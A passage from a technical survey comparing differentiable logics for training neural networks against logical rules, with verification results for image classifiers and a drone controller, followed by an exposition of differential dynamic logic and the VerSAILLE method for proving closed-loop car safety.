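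Their project description defines the p-mean, the geometric mean (its value at p = 0) and the essential supremum and infimum, all for functions that may take infinite values. It lists ten properties that they are still working to prove, including the laws for "not" and "if … then" and the limits as p goes to plus or minus infinity. The work requires a more general version of Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on integrals of products, and it uncovered a bug in the library's power function. One listed property, that the p-mean over part of a region is at most the p-mean over the whole for every p, will need rewording because the inequality is reversed for negative p. For example, with p = −1, the constant function 1 has p-mean 1 over the whole region and 2 over half of it.

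Marulanda Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) continue the project in *Quantifiers for differentiable logics in Rocq (Extended Abstract)*, whose summary still presents soundness and completeness as goals. The 2026 formalisation by Affeldt and colleagues leaves quantifiers out. Its closest result is a machine-checked proof that Varnai and Dimarogonas's conjunction, a finite "for all", converges to the minimum.

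In Vehicle, engineers can already write "forall x" over an infinite set of inputs, which the *Quantifiers* page lists as fully supported for training and partially supported for verification. They still lack a proof system in which the number has a logical meaning. Capucci's December 2025 talk *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic* sketched the intended semantics of a first-order quantitative linear logic with p-means as quantifiers, but no full account of such a logic appears to have been published by early October 2026. Capucci and colleagues prove adequacy for quantitative linear logic only for propositional specifications, which have no quantifiers, although the perturbation robustness property that motivates their paper begins with "for all x".

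## Do networks trained on logical losses pass verification?

A low logical loss shows only that the training search found no serious violation. Researchers have trained networks with different logics and then used a network verifier to check whether each network's rule holds for every input. Many of these networks still broke their rule at inputs that training had missed. Quantitative linear logic did much better on some rules in tests from May 2026, but it isn't yet clear which of its features made the difference.

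### Accuracy, security and proof

The tests score each network in four ways. Prediction accuracy is the share of test inputs the network gets right. The other three measures use the box of inputs within ε of each test input. Constraint accuracy is the share of random points in these boxes at which the rule holds. Constraint security is the share of boxes in which an attack, such as projected gradient descent, finds no violation. Verified satisfaction is the share of boxes in which a verifier proves that no violation exists.

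A proof rules out every attack, so verified satisfaction can't be higher than constraint security for the same boxes, but it can be far lower. In one test, Flinkow and colleagues used Gödel logic to train networks that read handwritten digits, with the rule that small changes to an image must not change the answer. Constraint security was 94.7%, but the verifier couldn't prove the rule for any box. It ran out of time on only 0.4% of them, so it found a real violation in nearly all the rest.

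The attack missed these violations because it followed the slope of the Gödel loss, which is flat wherever the rule holds. It did hardly better than random sampling, where the rule held at 95.3% of points. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same networks with the loss from quantitative linear logic, which still has a slope where a rule holds, constraint security fell to 0.3%. Training had also used the Gödel loss to search for violations, so it probably found few of the inputs it was meant to correct.

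### Better results under attack

In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) tested DL2 and seven fuzzy logics, some of which define "and" the same way and differ only in how they define implication. They trained image classifiers on four public data sets. An earlier version of the study had applied the rules only to images in the training data, where violations were rare. This version used an attack to search for violations around each image, and an automatic method to balance the logical loss against the prediction loss. In the final tests, the attack ran for twice as many steps as in training.

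The table shows constraint security for three of the data sets, with prediction accuracy in brackets.

| Data set | No logic | DL2 | Fuzzy logics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), ε = 0.4 | 0.02% (99.2%) | 80.8% (93.0%) | 93.5% (91.0%) |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), ε = 0.2 | 0.02% (89.8%) | 58.1% (79.2%) | 86.9% (75.2%) |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), ε = 16/255 | 63.6% (98.7%) | 88.6% (98.3%) | 92.8–94.2% (98.1–98.3%) |

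For the first two data sets, the rule was perturbation robustness, which requires that no output probability change by more than 0.1. This rule contains a single comparison, so all the fuzzy logics give the same loss. Networks trained to follow it lost a lot of accuracy, up to 14.6 percentage points on the clothing data set.

The traffic-sign rule tests "and" and "or". It sorts the signs into six groups, such as speed limits and danger signs, and requires the combined probability of each group to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. The logics' theoretical properties predicted their ranking poorly. Łukasiewicz logic scored highest, although its conjunction isn't shadow-lifting and has a large flat region, and DL2 scored lowest of the logics despite its shadow-lifting conjunction.

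A test of implications exposed another problem. The rule had one half for even digits and one for odd digits, and each half applied only if the network gave those digits a high combined probability. On a balanced set of images, each half should apply about half the time, but with four of the logics, one half never applied. The networks had learned to satisfy that half by keeping the probability below the threshold, which a high score for the rule would not reveal. A network cannot satisfy the car's rule, "if d ≤ 10, then a ≤ −4", in this way, because its condition depends on the gap, which is an input. Whenever a rule's condition depends on the network's own output, it is necessary to check how often the condition is met.

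The attacks in this comparison used each logic's own loss, so the scores may be too high for the same reason as the Gödel score above. The study also included verification. According to *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026), every logic clearly improved the measured satisfaction of the rules, but none provided strong formal guarantees.

### The 2026 tests of quantitative linear logic

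In quantitative linear logic, the loss of a comparison is negative when the comparison holds by some margin, and log-sum-exp functions replace minimum and maximum. Flinkow and colleagues compared this logic with DL2, four fuzzy logics and Varnai and Dimarogonas's connectives for signal temporal logic. The tests used images, which have no time dimension, so they did not involve the temporal operators.

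They used the digits, the clothing images and 340 photographs of dice, 68 of them for testing. The networks were very small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels, because verification becomes much slower as networks grow. For each combination of logic and rule, they trained networks from five random starting points. The verifier Marabou had 30 seconds for each box, on a fixed random selection of test images. Even with these limits, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

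The strictest rule, classification robustness, requires the correct class to keep the highest score throughout the box. These are the results for digits at ε = 0.2, in per cent. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five networks.

| Logic | Prediction accuracy | Security, own attack | Security, quantitative linear logic attack | Verified | Undecided after 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
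| None | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 97.5 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Signal temporal logic | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Quantitative linear logic | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 |

Networks trained with quantitative linear logic have the lowest security under each logic's own attack, but the highest verified satisfaction. The training lowers accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The lead over DL2 in verified satisfaction can't be due to undecided boxes, because DL2 would average only 36.8% even if all its undecided boxes satisfied the rule.

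The spread across networks is a bigger concern. DL2's standard deviation is twice its mean, so one of its five networks must account for most of the result. Verified shares of 49, 1, 1, 1 and 0%, for example, would produce exactly these figures. The two logics' means differ by 35.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14, so quantitative linear logic likely has a real advantage, but five networks per logic are too few to show how large it is. At half the radius, ε = 0.1, quantitative linear logic varies much less, at 88.2 ± 2.7%, while DL2 reaches 38.6 ± 40.9%.

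The next table gives verified satisfaction for the other tests, in per cent. Both logics with adjustable softness use a setting of 5.

| Rule | No logic | DL2 | Signal temporal logic | Quantitative linear logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, clothing, ε = 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.2 ± 9.6 |
| Strong classification robustness, digits, ε = 0.1 | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
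| Strong classification robustness, clothing, ε = 0.2 | 0.0 | 15.2 ± 9.3 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 |
| Clothing/footwear, ε = 0.1 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 87.2 ± 12.3 |
| Dice, not both opposite faces, ε = 4/255 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 69.7 ± 17.4 |
| Dice, exactly one of two opposite faces, ε = 4/255 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

Despite its name, strong classification robustness is the weaker kind. It only requires the correct class's score to stay above a fixed threshold, so another class may still score higher. Adding the same number to all ten scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a network can satisfy this rule by raising every score equally, without getting better at telling the classes apart. The two logics tie exactly because the rule has no "and" or "or" and they treat a single comparison identically.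 On digits, the verifier left the remaining 6.6% of boxes undecided and found no violations.

The clothing/footwear rule requires that, for an image of a garment, the correct class score higher than every footwear class, and the reverse for footwear. The paper's introduction reports 97.4% for this rule, while its main table reports 87.2%. Both figures are for quantitative linear logic, but the main table uses hardness p = 5, and the higher figure comes from p = 1 in the appendix. The results at p = 2 and p = 10 are 90.4% and 88.0%. Choosing the best of four settings after seeing the test results overstates how well the logic does, though even the worst setting is far ahead of DL2. The softest setting, p = 1, also had the lowest accuracy, 84.4%, compared with 87.4% for networks trained without logic.

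On dice, a network can satisfy the rule against predicting two opposite faces together by predicting neither. When the rule instead required exactly one face from each opposite pair, no logic exceeded 15%. The fuzzy logics did no better than training without logic on either dice rule. Flinkow and colleagues claim substantially higher verified rates than any competing logic on every rule in their main comparison, but the ties on strong classification robustness contradict this. On the easier dice rule, which appears only in the appendix, the connectives from signal temporal logic did about as well.

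### Which feature helps?

The cleanest test is strong classification robustness, where DL2 differs from quantitative linear logic only in cutting the loss off at 0 once the comparison holds. Removing the cut-off raised verified satisfaction on digits from 24.2% to 93.4%. This fits Flinkow and colleagues' suspicion that DL2's flat loss hampers the search for violations. But without the cut-off, the loss also keeps falling after the network has met the threshold, so the network may simply build up a safety margin. In the car example, DL2's loss reaches 0 when the network outputs −4 m/s², while the other loss is lower at −4.5 than at −4. Training with DL2 on a stricter threshold than the one to be verified could separate the two effects, but the experiments used the same formula for training and verification.

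The cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because the connectives from signal temporal logic have no cut-off either, and they failed on classification robustness. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the slopes of those connectives differ more from the slopes of the maximum than the slopes of their own connectives do. They also take the weak results of the fuzzy logics as support for shadow-lifting. Product logic weakens this argument, because its conjunction is shadow-lifting and it did as badly as the others. It is also unclear whether approximating the maximum closely helps, since the softest setting did best on the clothing/footwear rule. Flinkow and colleagues concede that their experiments can't separate the effect of the connectives from that of the range of loss values.

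The results also depend heavily on the details of the experiment. Flinkow (2026) presented an earlier version of the dice test in January, in *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks*. In that version, DL2 reached 83.8% verified satisfaction at ε = 4/255 for the rule against predicting opposite faces. It reached 51.5% in Flinkow and Monahan's March slides and 13.5% in May. The new logic reached 100% in both the January and March slides, with a loss of about 7 or 8 percentage points of accuracy. In May it reached about 70 to 83%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Its definition also changed between March and May, from using a smoothed ReLU for comparisons to using the plain difference.

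Flinkow and colleagues designed both the new logic and these tests. They used the same training settings for every logic, without individual tuning, which is even-handed but may suit some logics better than others. They describe the experiments as demonstrations that don't reflect real applications. It would be valuable for an independent group to repeat them with more networks per logic.

### A controller for a gliding drone

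Classifying images is very different from controlling a braking car. The closest test of a learned controller uses a small drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, *Alsomitra macrocarpa*. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues simulated its flight in two dimensions in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025). Every half second, a network reads six quantities that describe the drone's position and motion, and shifts the centre of mass to pitch the nose up or down. The drone should follow a straight line sloping down at 45 degrees. The network learned by imitating a conventional controller over nine simulated flights.

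Logical training of such a controller has to cover large regions, not only small boxes around examples. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the attack search any region with fixed lower and upper limits for each input. For the car, the region could be all gaps from 0 to 10 m and all speeds from 10 to 20 m/s.

One rule requires the network to pitch the drone up if it is just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly. This behaviour is absent from the training data. Flinkow and Monahan report these results for the rule.

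| Training | Root-mean-square error | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 0.00036 | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 0.00123 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.00116 | 100% | 92.2% |

The rule completely changed the network's behaviour, but the error in imitating the conventional controller more than tripled. Some of this increase is unavoidable if the conventional controller would break the rule.

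The verification results don't match this table. When Kessler and colleagues checked what appears to be the same rule with Marabou, every network passed, including the one trained without logic. A network that satisfies a rule everywhere in a region can't violate it at every random point there, so the two tests must have differed in their networks, their regions or how they encoded the rule. One possible cause is that "just above the line" relates height to horizontal distance, while the training method accepts only fixed limits on each input. In any case, these results give no evidence that logical training helped.

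Another rule did show a difference. It requires the network to pitch down whenever the drone is at least y* above the line, and Kessler and colleagues looked for the smallest y* they could verify. It was 46 without logic, 30 with DL2 and 27 with Gödel logic. Adversarial training, which also uses no logic, reached 30. For the mirror-image rule below the line, y* was 42 for every network. The drone's horizontal position ranges only from about 0.5 to 42 in the same units, so Kessler and colleagues call such wide bands useless in practice. Every network they tested failed a rule that requires an output in a narrow middle range when the drone is close to the line and its nose points down at about 45 degrees.

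All these rules are open-loop. To check the closed loop, Kessler and colleagues used CORA, which computes a region containing every state the system can reach. They verified that a controller from adversarial training brings the drone to within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, but the check failed for the plain network. They caution that this difference may partly reflect how well each network had learned to imitate the original. The check covered a range of starting heights but only one starting value for each of the other five quantities, and some runs took over eight hours. Kessler and colleagues did not report results of this check for the controllers trained with DL2 or Gödel logic.

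### Training on proven bounds

Certified training addresses the gap between attacks and proofs by training the network to lower an upper bound on the violation throughout a box of inputs, rather than the violation at the worst input a search finds. If the bound reaches 0, the rule holds everywhere in the box, apart from rounding errors.

A common way to compute the bound is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through each layer. For example, the small network from the discussion of Lipschitz constants has h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and the output 1.5h₁ + 1.5h₂. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, then h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so the bound on the output is 1.5 × 1.2 + 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6. The true maximum is 3.3, because x₂ cancels out in the sum h₁ + h₂.

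Suppose the output must not exceed 3.5. The network already meets this limit, but the bound is 0.1 above it, so training still changes the weights. Lowering both output weights to 1.45 reduces the bound to 3.48 and completes the proof. This also lowers the output throughout the box, which may reduce accuracy.

The bounds used in training are quick to compute but loose, so researchers usually run a slower verifier afterwards. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) does this for all its data sets except the digits, on machines with four H100 graphics processors each. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change can alter the answer. This is the same as verified satisfaction of classification robustness, the rule on which quantitative linear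 logic reached 46%.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents AD-CERT, a method that adds distillation, in which one network learns from another, to certified training. The paper reports that AD-CERT had the highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks in every setting tested, including the colour-image datasets CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For the larger input changes on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255), an architecture designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 did better. A rival distillation method, CC-DIST, generally had higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy, so certified training also lowers ordinary accuracy.

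Flinkow and colleagues did not compare logical losses with certified training, so their results don't show whether a logical loss is competitive for perturbation robustness. Certified training is the more natural choice for that single property, because it lowers a bound that can itself serve as a proof. A differentiable logic has the advantage when a rule combines several conditions, as the traffic-sign and dice rules do.

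The two approaches could also be combined. Maximum, minimum and their log-sum-exp versions never decrease when one of their terms increases. Upper bounds on the losses of individual comparisons therefore give an upper bound on the loss of any formula that joins them with "and" and "or". Training could lower this bound directly instead of relying on an attack that might miss a violation. The bound would be looser than for a single comparison because it is calculated as if every comparison reached its worst value at the same input.

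## Differential dynamic logic: proving safety for all time

A network verifier proves open-loop properties, but the car's safety also depends on how it moves between the network's outputs, over a drive of any length. Differential dynamic logic (dL) treats the decisions and the motion together, using formulas that contain whole programs with differential equations. Its proof rules reduce statements about these programs to simpler ones, in the best case to plain arithmetic. *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems* (Platzer, 2008) presented such rules and applied them to the European Train Control System.

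### Programs that contain differential equations

A hybrid program describes a controller and the physics it acts on. In *Logics of Dynamical Systems*, Platzer (2012) builds these programs from six constructions.

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e at once |
| ?Q | carries on if Q is true at this moment, and otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |
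| α; β | runs α and then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α* | repeats α any number of times, including zero |

The condition Q in a differential equation is its domain. A program usually has many possible runs, because it doesn't fix which choices are made, how many times a loop repeats or how long a differential equation is followed. The logic doesn't assign probabilities to these runs.

The car's controller either brakes fully or, if some condition χ holds, accelerates fully:

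control: a := −b ∪ (?χ; a := A)

What χ has to be will come out of the proof. The car then moves until the next decision:

motion: t := 0; (d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T)

Here ∧ means "and", and t is a clock. The domain keeps a braking car from rolling backwards and ends the motion within T seconds. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) uses the same kind of clock for a car approaching a stop sign.

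Two operators turn a program into a formula. [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one run. The car's requirement is

v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2bd → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0,

together with the assumptions that b is positive and that A and T are not negative. In words, if the car can still stop when it starts, then the gap is at least 0 after any number of rounds of control and motion. This covers every instant and not only the moments of decision, because the motion may end after any length of time. Each moment of a drive is therefore the end of some run. And since A, b and T remain symbols, one proof covers all their possible values.

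The operators can also be nested. The formula [(control; motion)*]⟨brake⟩(v = 0 ∧ d ≥ 0), where "brake" stands for braking at rate b, means that after every drive it is still possible to stop short of the obstacle.

### Taking the program apart

Most of the proof consists of replacing a program by its parts. Platzer's axioms for this are equivalences, and a proof normally uses them from left to right:

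- [x := e] φ(x) ↔ φ(e)
- [?Q] φ ↔ (Q → φ)
- [α; β] φ ↔ [α][β] φ
- [α ∪ β] φ ↔ [α] φ ∧ [β] φ
- [α*] φ ↔ φ ∧ [α][α*] φ

For example, the axiom for choice splits the proof about the car's control into a braking case and an accelerating case. The axiom for tests then makes χ an assumption of the accelerating case.

The axiom for loops is less helpful because it unrolls only one round and leaves the loop in place. Ten uses cover at most 5 s of driving. Unrolling can reveal a mistake in the controller, but proving safety for a drive of unlimited length requires induction. If φ → [α]φ holds in every state, then φ → [α*]φ does too, and φ is called a loop invariant.

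The requirement d ≥ 0 is not a loop invariant itself. A car that is 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it, and no longer does one round later. The invariant has to include the speed:

J: v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2bd.

The initial condition is J, so J is true at the start. J also implies d ≥ 0, because v² is never negative and b is positive. The remaining step is to show that one round of control and motion preserves J.

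### Braking, without solving the equation

One way to handle the braking case is to solve the differential equation. After t seconds of braking the gap is d − vt + bt²/2, and the formula "for all t ≥ 0, this is at least 0" no longer contains a program. Platzer uses this method on a car that brakes before a stop light. He starts from the false conjecture that such a car never passes the light, and the axioms reduce it to the missing condition, which is v² ≤ 2bd in the notation used here.

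The other way uses only the rates of change. To prove that a quantity e stays at or above 0, it is enough that e ≥ 0 at the start and that its rate of change is never negative inside the domain. The inequality e ≥ 0 is then a differential invariant. For the car, take e = 2bd − v². By the ordinary rules of calculus,

e′ = 2b·d′ − 2v·v′.

During braking d′ = −v and v′ = −b, so both 2bd and v² change at the rate −2bv. Their difference has the rate

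e′ = −2bv + 2bv = 0.

It therefore never changes, so v² ≤ 2bd stays true while the car brakes. The other half of J, v ≥ 0, is part of the domain and needs no further proof.

The difference also stays constant in the earlier drive, where b = 5. At 20 m/s and 45 m, it is 450 − 400 = 50. After 3 s, the car is at 5 m/s and 7.5 m, and it is 75 − 25 = 50. When the speed reaches 0, 10d must equal 50, so the car stops 5 m short.

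The equation for a braking car is this easy to solve. But the solutions of many differential equations can't be written as formulas, and others contain sines or exponentials, which make the remaining arithmetic much harder. The rate of change of a polynomial along a polynomial differential equation, however, is always another polynomial.

### When accelerating is safe

At an acceleration a, the same calculation gives e′ = −2v(a + b), so the reserve e = 2bd − v² shrinks whenever the car is moving and a > −b. At 20 m/s and a = 2, it shrinks at a rate of 280 per second. Accelerating can therefore preserve J only if the reserve is large enough to last until the next decision.

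After t seconds of full acceleration, the speed is v + At and the gap is d − vt − At²/2. J requires

(v + At)² ≤ 2b(d − vt − At²/2).

Expanding the square and dividing by 2b gives

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (2vAt + A²t²)/(2b) + vt + At²/2.

The middle fraction is A/b times (vt + At²/2), so it combines with the last two terms. The right-hand side grows with t, so the worst case is t = T, and the condition χ is

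d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

The term v²/(2b) is the stopping distance from the current speed. The car covers AT²/2 + vT before the next decision, and it needs A/b times that distance as extra room to stop because it will then be moving faster. With v = 20, b = 5, A = 2 and T = 0.5, the required distance is 40 + 1.4 × 10.25 = 54.35 m, the figure derived earlier for this one speed. At 10 m/s it is 17.35 m.

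Platzer considers a controller that may accelerate whenever v ≤ 20, a plausible condition that he notes is not enough for most purposes. At 20 m/s, the controller would let the car accelerate with a gap of only 41 m, which is 13.35 m too short.

Proving this case from rates of change alone requires an intermediate step. Let v₀ and d₀ be the speed and the gap at the moment of decision. Then v = v₀ + At, because both sides start equal and grow at the rate A. The proof must also show that d = d₀ − v₀t − At²/2. Here the left side changes at the rate −v and the right side at −(v₀ + At), and these rates are equal only because v = v₀ + At. The proof must therefore establish the speed formula first and add it to the domain of the differential equation, which excludes no run because every run already satisfies the formula.

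This step is a differential cut, which resembles the cut rule of the sequent calculus. Gentzen showed that in standard logic, cuts shorten proofs without making anything new provable. Platzer found, however, that some properties of differential equations cannot be proved without differential cuts.

A neural network can choose any acceleration between full braking and full acceleration. To allow this in the controller, we replace a := A by a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A), where a := * sets a to an arbitrary number. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), which verifies control envelopes in dL, also pairs arbitrary assignments with a test. For the car, χ still works. The reserve shrinks at the rate 2v(a + b), and both v and a + b are largest under full acceleration, so any other choice leaves at least as large a reserve.

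### Adding a variable that isn't there

A property can stay true without being a differential invariant. Suppose air resistance slows a coasting car according to v′ = −v. The speed keeps falling but never reaches 0, so v > 0 stays true. However, v > 0 is not a differential invariant, because v′ is negative.

The remedy is a differential ghost, a new variable with its own differential equation that exists only for the proof. Let y′ = y/2, and choose the starting value of y so that v·y² = 1. The rate of v·y² is

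v′·y² + 2vy·y′ = −vy² + vy² = 0.

The product stays at 1, so v must stay positive. The ghost has no effect on the car.

The new equation must be linear in y. An equation such as y′ = y² can send y to infinity in finite time, which would end the run early, so the proof would not cover what the car does afterwards. Platzer and Tan (2019), in *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization*, show that differential invariants, cuts and ghosts together can prove every true invariant that consists of equations joined by "and" and "or". For inequalities, they add axioms about the existence and uniqueness of solutions and a form of induction over the real numbers.

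### What completeness means here

No system of rules that a computer could apply can prove every true formula of dL. Platzer (2012) explains in *The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems* that programs without differential equations can define whole-number arithmetic, and so can differential equations on their own. Gödel's incompleteness theorem therefore applies to each half of the logic.

The completeness theorems for dL are relative, meaning that the rules can derive every true dL formula if all true formulas of a simpler kind are assumed. In the 2008 version, the simpler formulas are those of real arithmetic extended with statements of the form [x′ = f(x)]F, where F is arithmetic. The theorem doesn't provide a way to answer every question about differential equations, but it shows that loops, tests and choices add no difficulty in principle, because anyone who could answer those questions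 could also answer every question about hybrid programs.

The 2012 result, which is more surprising, reduces everything to programs without differential equations. These programs can approximate continuous motion by many short steps of length h, with the gap shrinking by hv and the speed by hb in each step. This approximation always has an error. Consider a car that brakes from 20 m/s with exactly 40 m to spare. The real motion ends at a gap of 0, but the approximation shows a collision at every step size. It ends 1 m past the obstacle with h = 0.1 s and 0.1 m past it with h = 0.01 s.

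Platzer's additional axiom allows for this error. For each time limit, it requires that all approximations with small enough time steps satisfy the condition with some fixed tolerance to spare. The weaker claim d > −0.01 meets this requirement, because steps shorter than 0.0005 s overshoot by less than 0.005 m. The axiom works for strict inequalities like this one, and Platzer extends the result to non-strict ones. For the car, d ≥ 0 is true exactly when d > −ε is true for every positive ε.

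The result for invariants is stronger and needs no imaginary supply of true formulas. Given a polynomial differential equation and a candidate P in real arithmetic, dL can decide whether P is an invariant. Platzer and Tan do this by checking successive rates of change, only a finite, computable number of which matter. For the braking car, suppose P is d ≥ 0. The successive rates of change of d are −v, b and 0. When d = 0 and v > 0, the first rate is negative, so the gap drops below 0 and d ≥ 0 is not an invariant.

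Such a disproof rules out only the candidate invariant. The car is safe from many starting states even though d ≥ 0 is not an invariant, and somebody still has to find v² ≤ 2bd. An earlier paper on the same axioms, *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (2018), calls the search for invariants the only remaining challenge. That is fair in theory, but in practice the arithmetic is also a challenge.

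### The price of real arithmetic

Once the proof rules have removed the program, a formula about real numbers remains, with quantifiers such as "for all t between 0 and T". Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every such formula if its terms are polynomials. The algorithm uses quantifier elimination, which replaces a formula with an equivalent one without quantifiers. For example, for a car that moves forwards, it reduces "for all t ≥ 0, d − vt + bt²/2 ≥ 0" to v² ≤ 2bd.

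The problem is running time, which can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables under cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the standard general method. For example, 2^(2^n) is 16 for n = 2 and about 4 billion for n = 5. The car's accelerating case already has six variables (d, v, t, A, b and T). It is easy because its formulas are short, but a model with several cars or with steering can produce arithmetic that no computer can finish in a practical amount of time.

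Platzer and Tan's axioms also reduce invariants containing exponentials, sines and cosines to arithmetic with those functions. But quantifier elimination is impossible with the exponential function, and arithmetic with sines and cosines is undecidable.

Platzer reports that decomposing the problem well can greatly reduce the effort of verification. He therefore sees human guidance as an advantage, since a system's designers often know which invariants it relies on.

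### KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is the main theorem prover for dL. Users can direct a proof interactively or use tactics, small programs that carry out many proof steps automatically. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses it to verify a model of a controller from Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving vehicles. The model, like the car's, is a loop of control and motion. One tactic solves differential equations and another eliminates quantifiers, both using the commercial Wolfram Engine.

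A mistake in the prover could make a false formula look proved, so it helps if the part that everyone must trust is small. Platzer (2016), in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, made this possible by writing the axioms as a finite list of ordinary formulas. A single rule replaces the symbols in an axiom with concrete formulas and programs, and rejects unsound replacements. For example, the axiom p → [α]p holds when α doesn't change any variable in p. Replacing p with d ≥ 0 and α with d′ = −1 would give the false conclusion that a shrinking gap never falls below 0. The rule rejects this replacement because the program changes d. Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated because this small core still checks every step.

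According to *RDFdL* (2026), KeYmaera X strongly supports proofs about every run of a system, but not proofs that the system can reach a goal, which use the operator "after some run". *RDFdL* therefore rewrites such a goal as a statement about every run. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) instead defines a fragment of dL specifically for reaching a goal. The prover's weakness matters for a car that has to reach a destination, but hardly at all for one that only has to avoid an obstacle.

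### A proof about the model

The theorem about the car applies to the hybrid program that models it, and errors in that program can make the proof easier. If someone adds d ≥ 0 to the domain of the motion, the differential equation has to stop when the car reaches the obstacle. Every run then ends with d ≥ 0, so the requirement holds even for a car without brakes. Leaving out the braking option has a similar effect, because the program then has no run that continues once χ fails, whereas a real car would keep moving. Both formulas are true, so a prover accepts them. Only a person who reads the model, or a separate proof that the controller always has an allowed action, will catch the error.

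Because b is a symbol, the physical assumption about braking can change without a new proof. On the wet road from the earlier example, b = 3, and the gap needed for accelerating at 20 m/s rises from 54.35 m to 83.75 m. But the controller must use the lower value of b, so somebody has to know that the road is wet.

The controller in the model also differs from the software in the car. dL calculates with exact real numbers, but a program might store the speed in millimetres per second as a 32-bit integer. At 50 m/s, the square of 50,000 would overflow to a negative number, and the check v² ≤ 2bd would pass at any gap. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* points out that KeYmaera X can't reason about Java code directly, so it combines dL for the physics with a separate logic for the Java controller.

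Finally, a failed proof is of little use to a training algorithm. If the condition for accelerating at 20 m/s were a gap of 54 m, which is 35 cm too short, the proof would fail in the same way as it would for a gap of 5 m. An engineer may be able to work out from the leftover arithmetic which assumption is missing, as with the car at the stop light, but it has no gradient that an optimiser could follow to better weights.

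## From a safety proof to a condition on the network

The proof about the car covers any controller that follows its control rules. It doesn't show that a particular network follows them, and a network with hundreds of neurons is far too large to analyze with dL's proof rules. VerSAILLE, a method that Teuber and colleagues presented in 2024, uses the dL proof to derive a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. A network verifier then checks this condition, so the network doesn't have to appear in the dL proof. This open-loop check establishes a closed-loop property with no time limit.

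### The steps of VerSAILLE

The method starts from a control envelope that someone has proved safe in dL. For the car, this is

control: a := −b ∪ (?χ; a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)).

As before, χ means that the gap is large enough for full acceleration to be safe. Engineers can write such an envelope themselves or take one from the control literature. *CESAR* (2023) describes a way to compute one. For a train that can accelerate or brake, the method produces a formula for when each action is safe.

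ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula about single decisions. Let a⁺ be the acceleration after the decision. ModelPlex starts with the dL formula ⟨control⟩(a = a⁺), which means that some run of the controller ends with this acceleration, and applies proof rules until no program is left. The choice becomes "or" and the tests become "and", so the result is

M: a⁺ = −b ∨ (χ ∧ −b ≤ a⁺ ≤ A).

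The network also has to enter the logic as a program, which Teuber and colleagues call its nondeterministic mirror. For a network f, it is

mirror: a⁺ := *; ?(a⁺ = f(d, v)); a := a⁺.

This program sets a⁺ to an arbitrary number and discards the run unless that number is the network's output. The test is written in ordinary arithmetic, where a neuron that computes h = max(z, 0), for instance, becomes "z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0". The resulting formula is huge, but nobody has to work with it, because the mirror only gives a precise meaning to the claim that the network has replaced the envelope.

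The verifier now searches for a state in which the car's invariant J holds but the network's output violates M. If no such state exists, the car is safe under the network's control:

J → [(mirror; motion)*] d ≥ 0.

The proof is by induction over the rounds of the loop. J holds at the start. Whenever J holds, the network's choice satisfies M, so the envelope allows it. The dL proof covers every choice the envelope allows, so J holds again after the motion.

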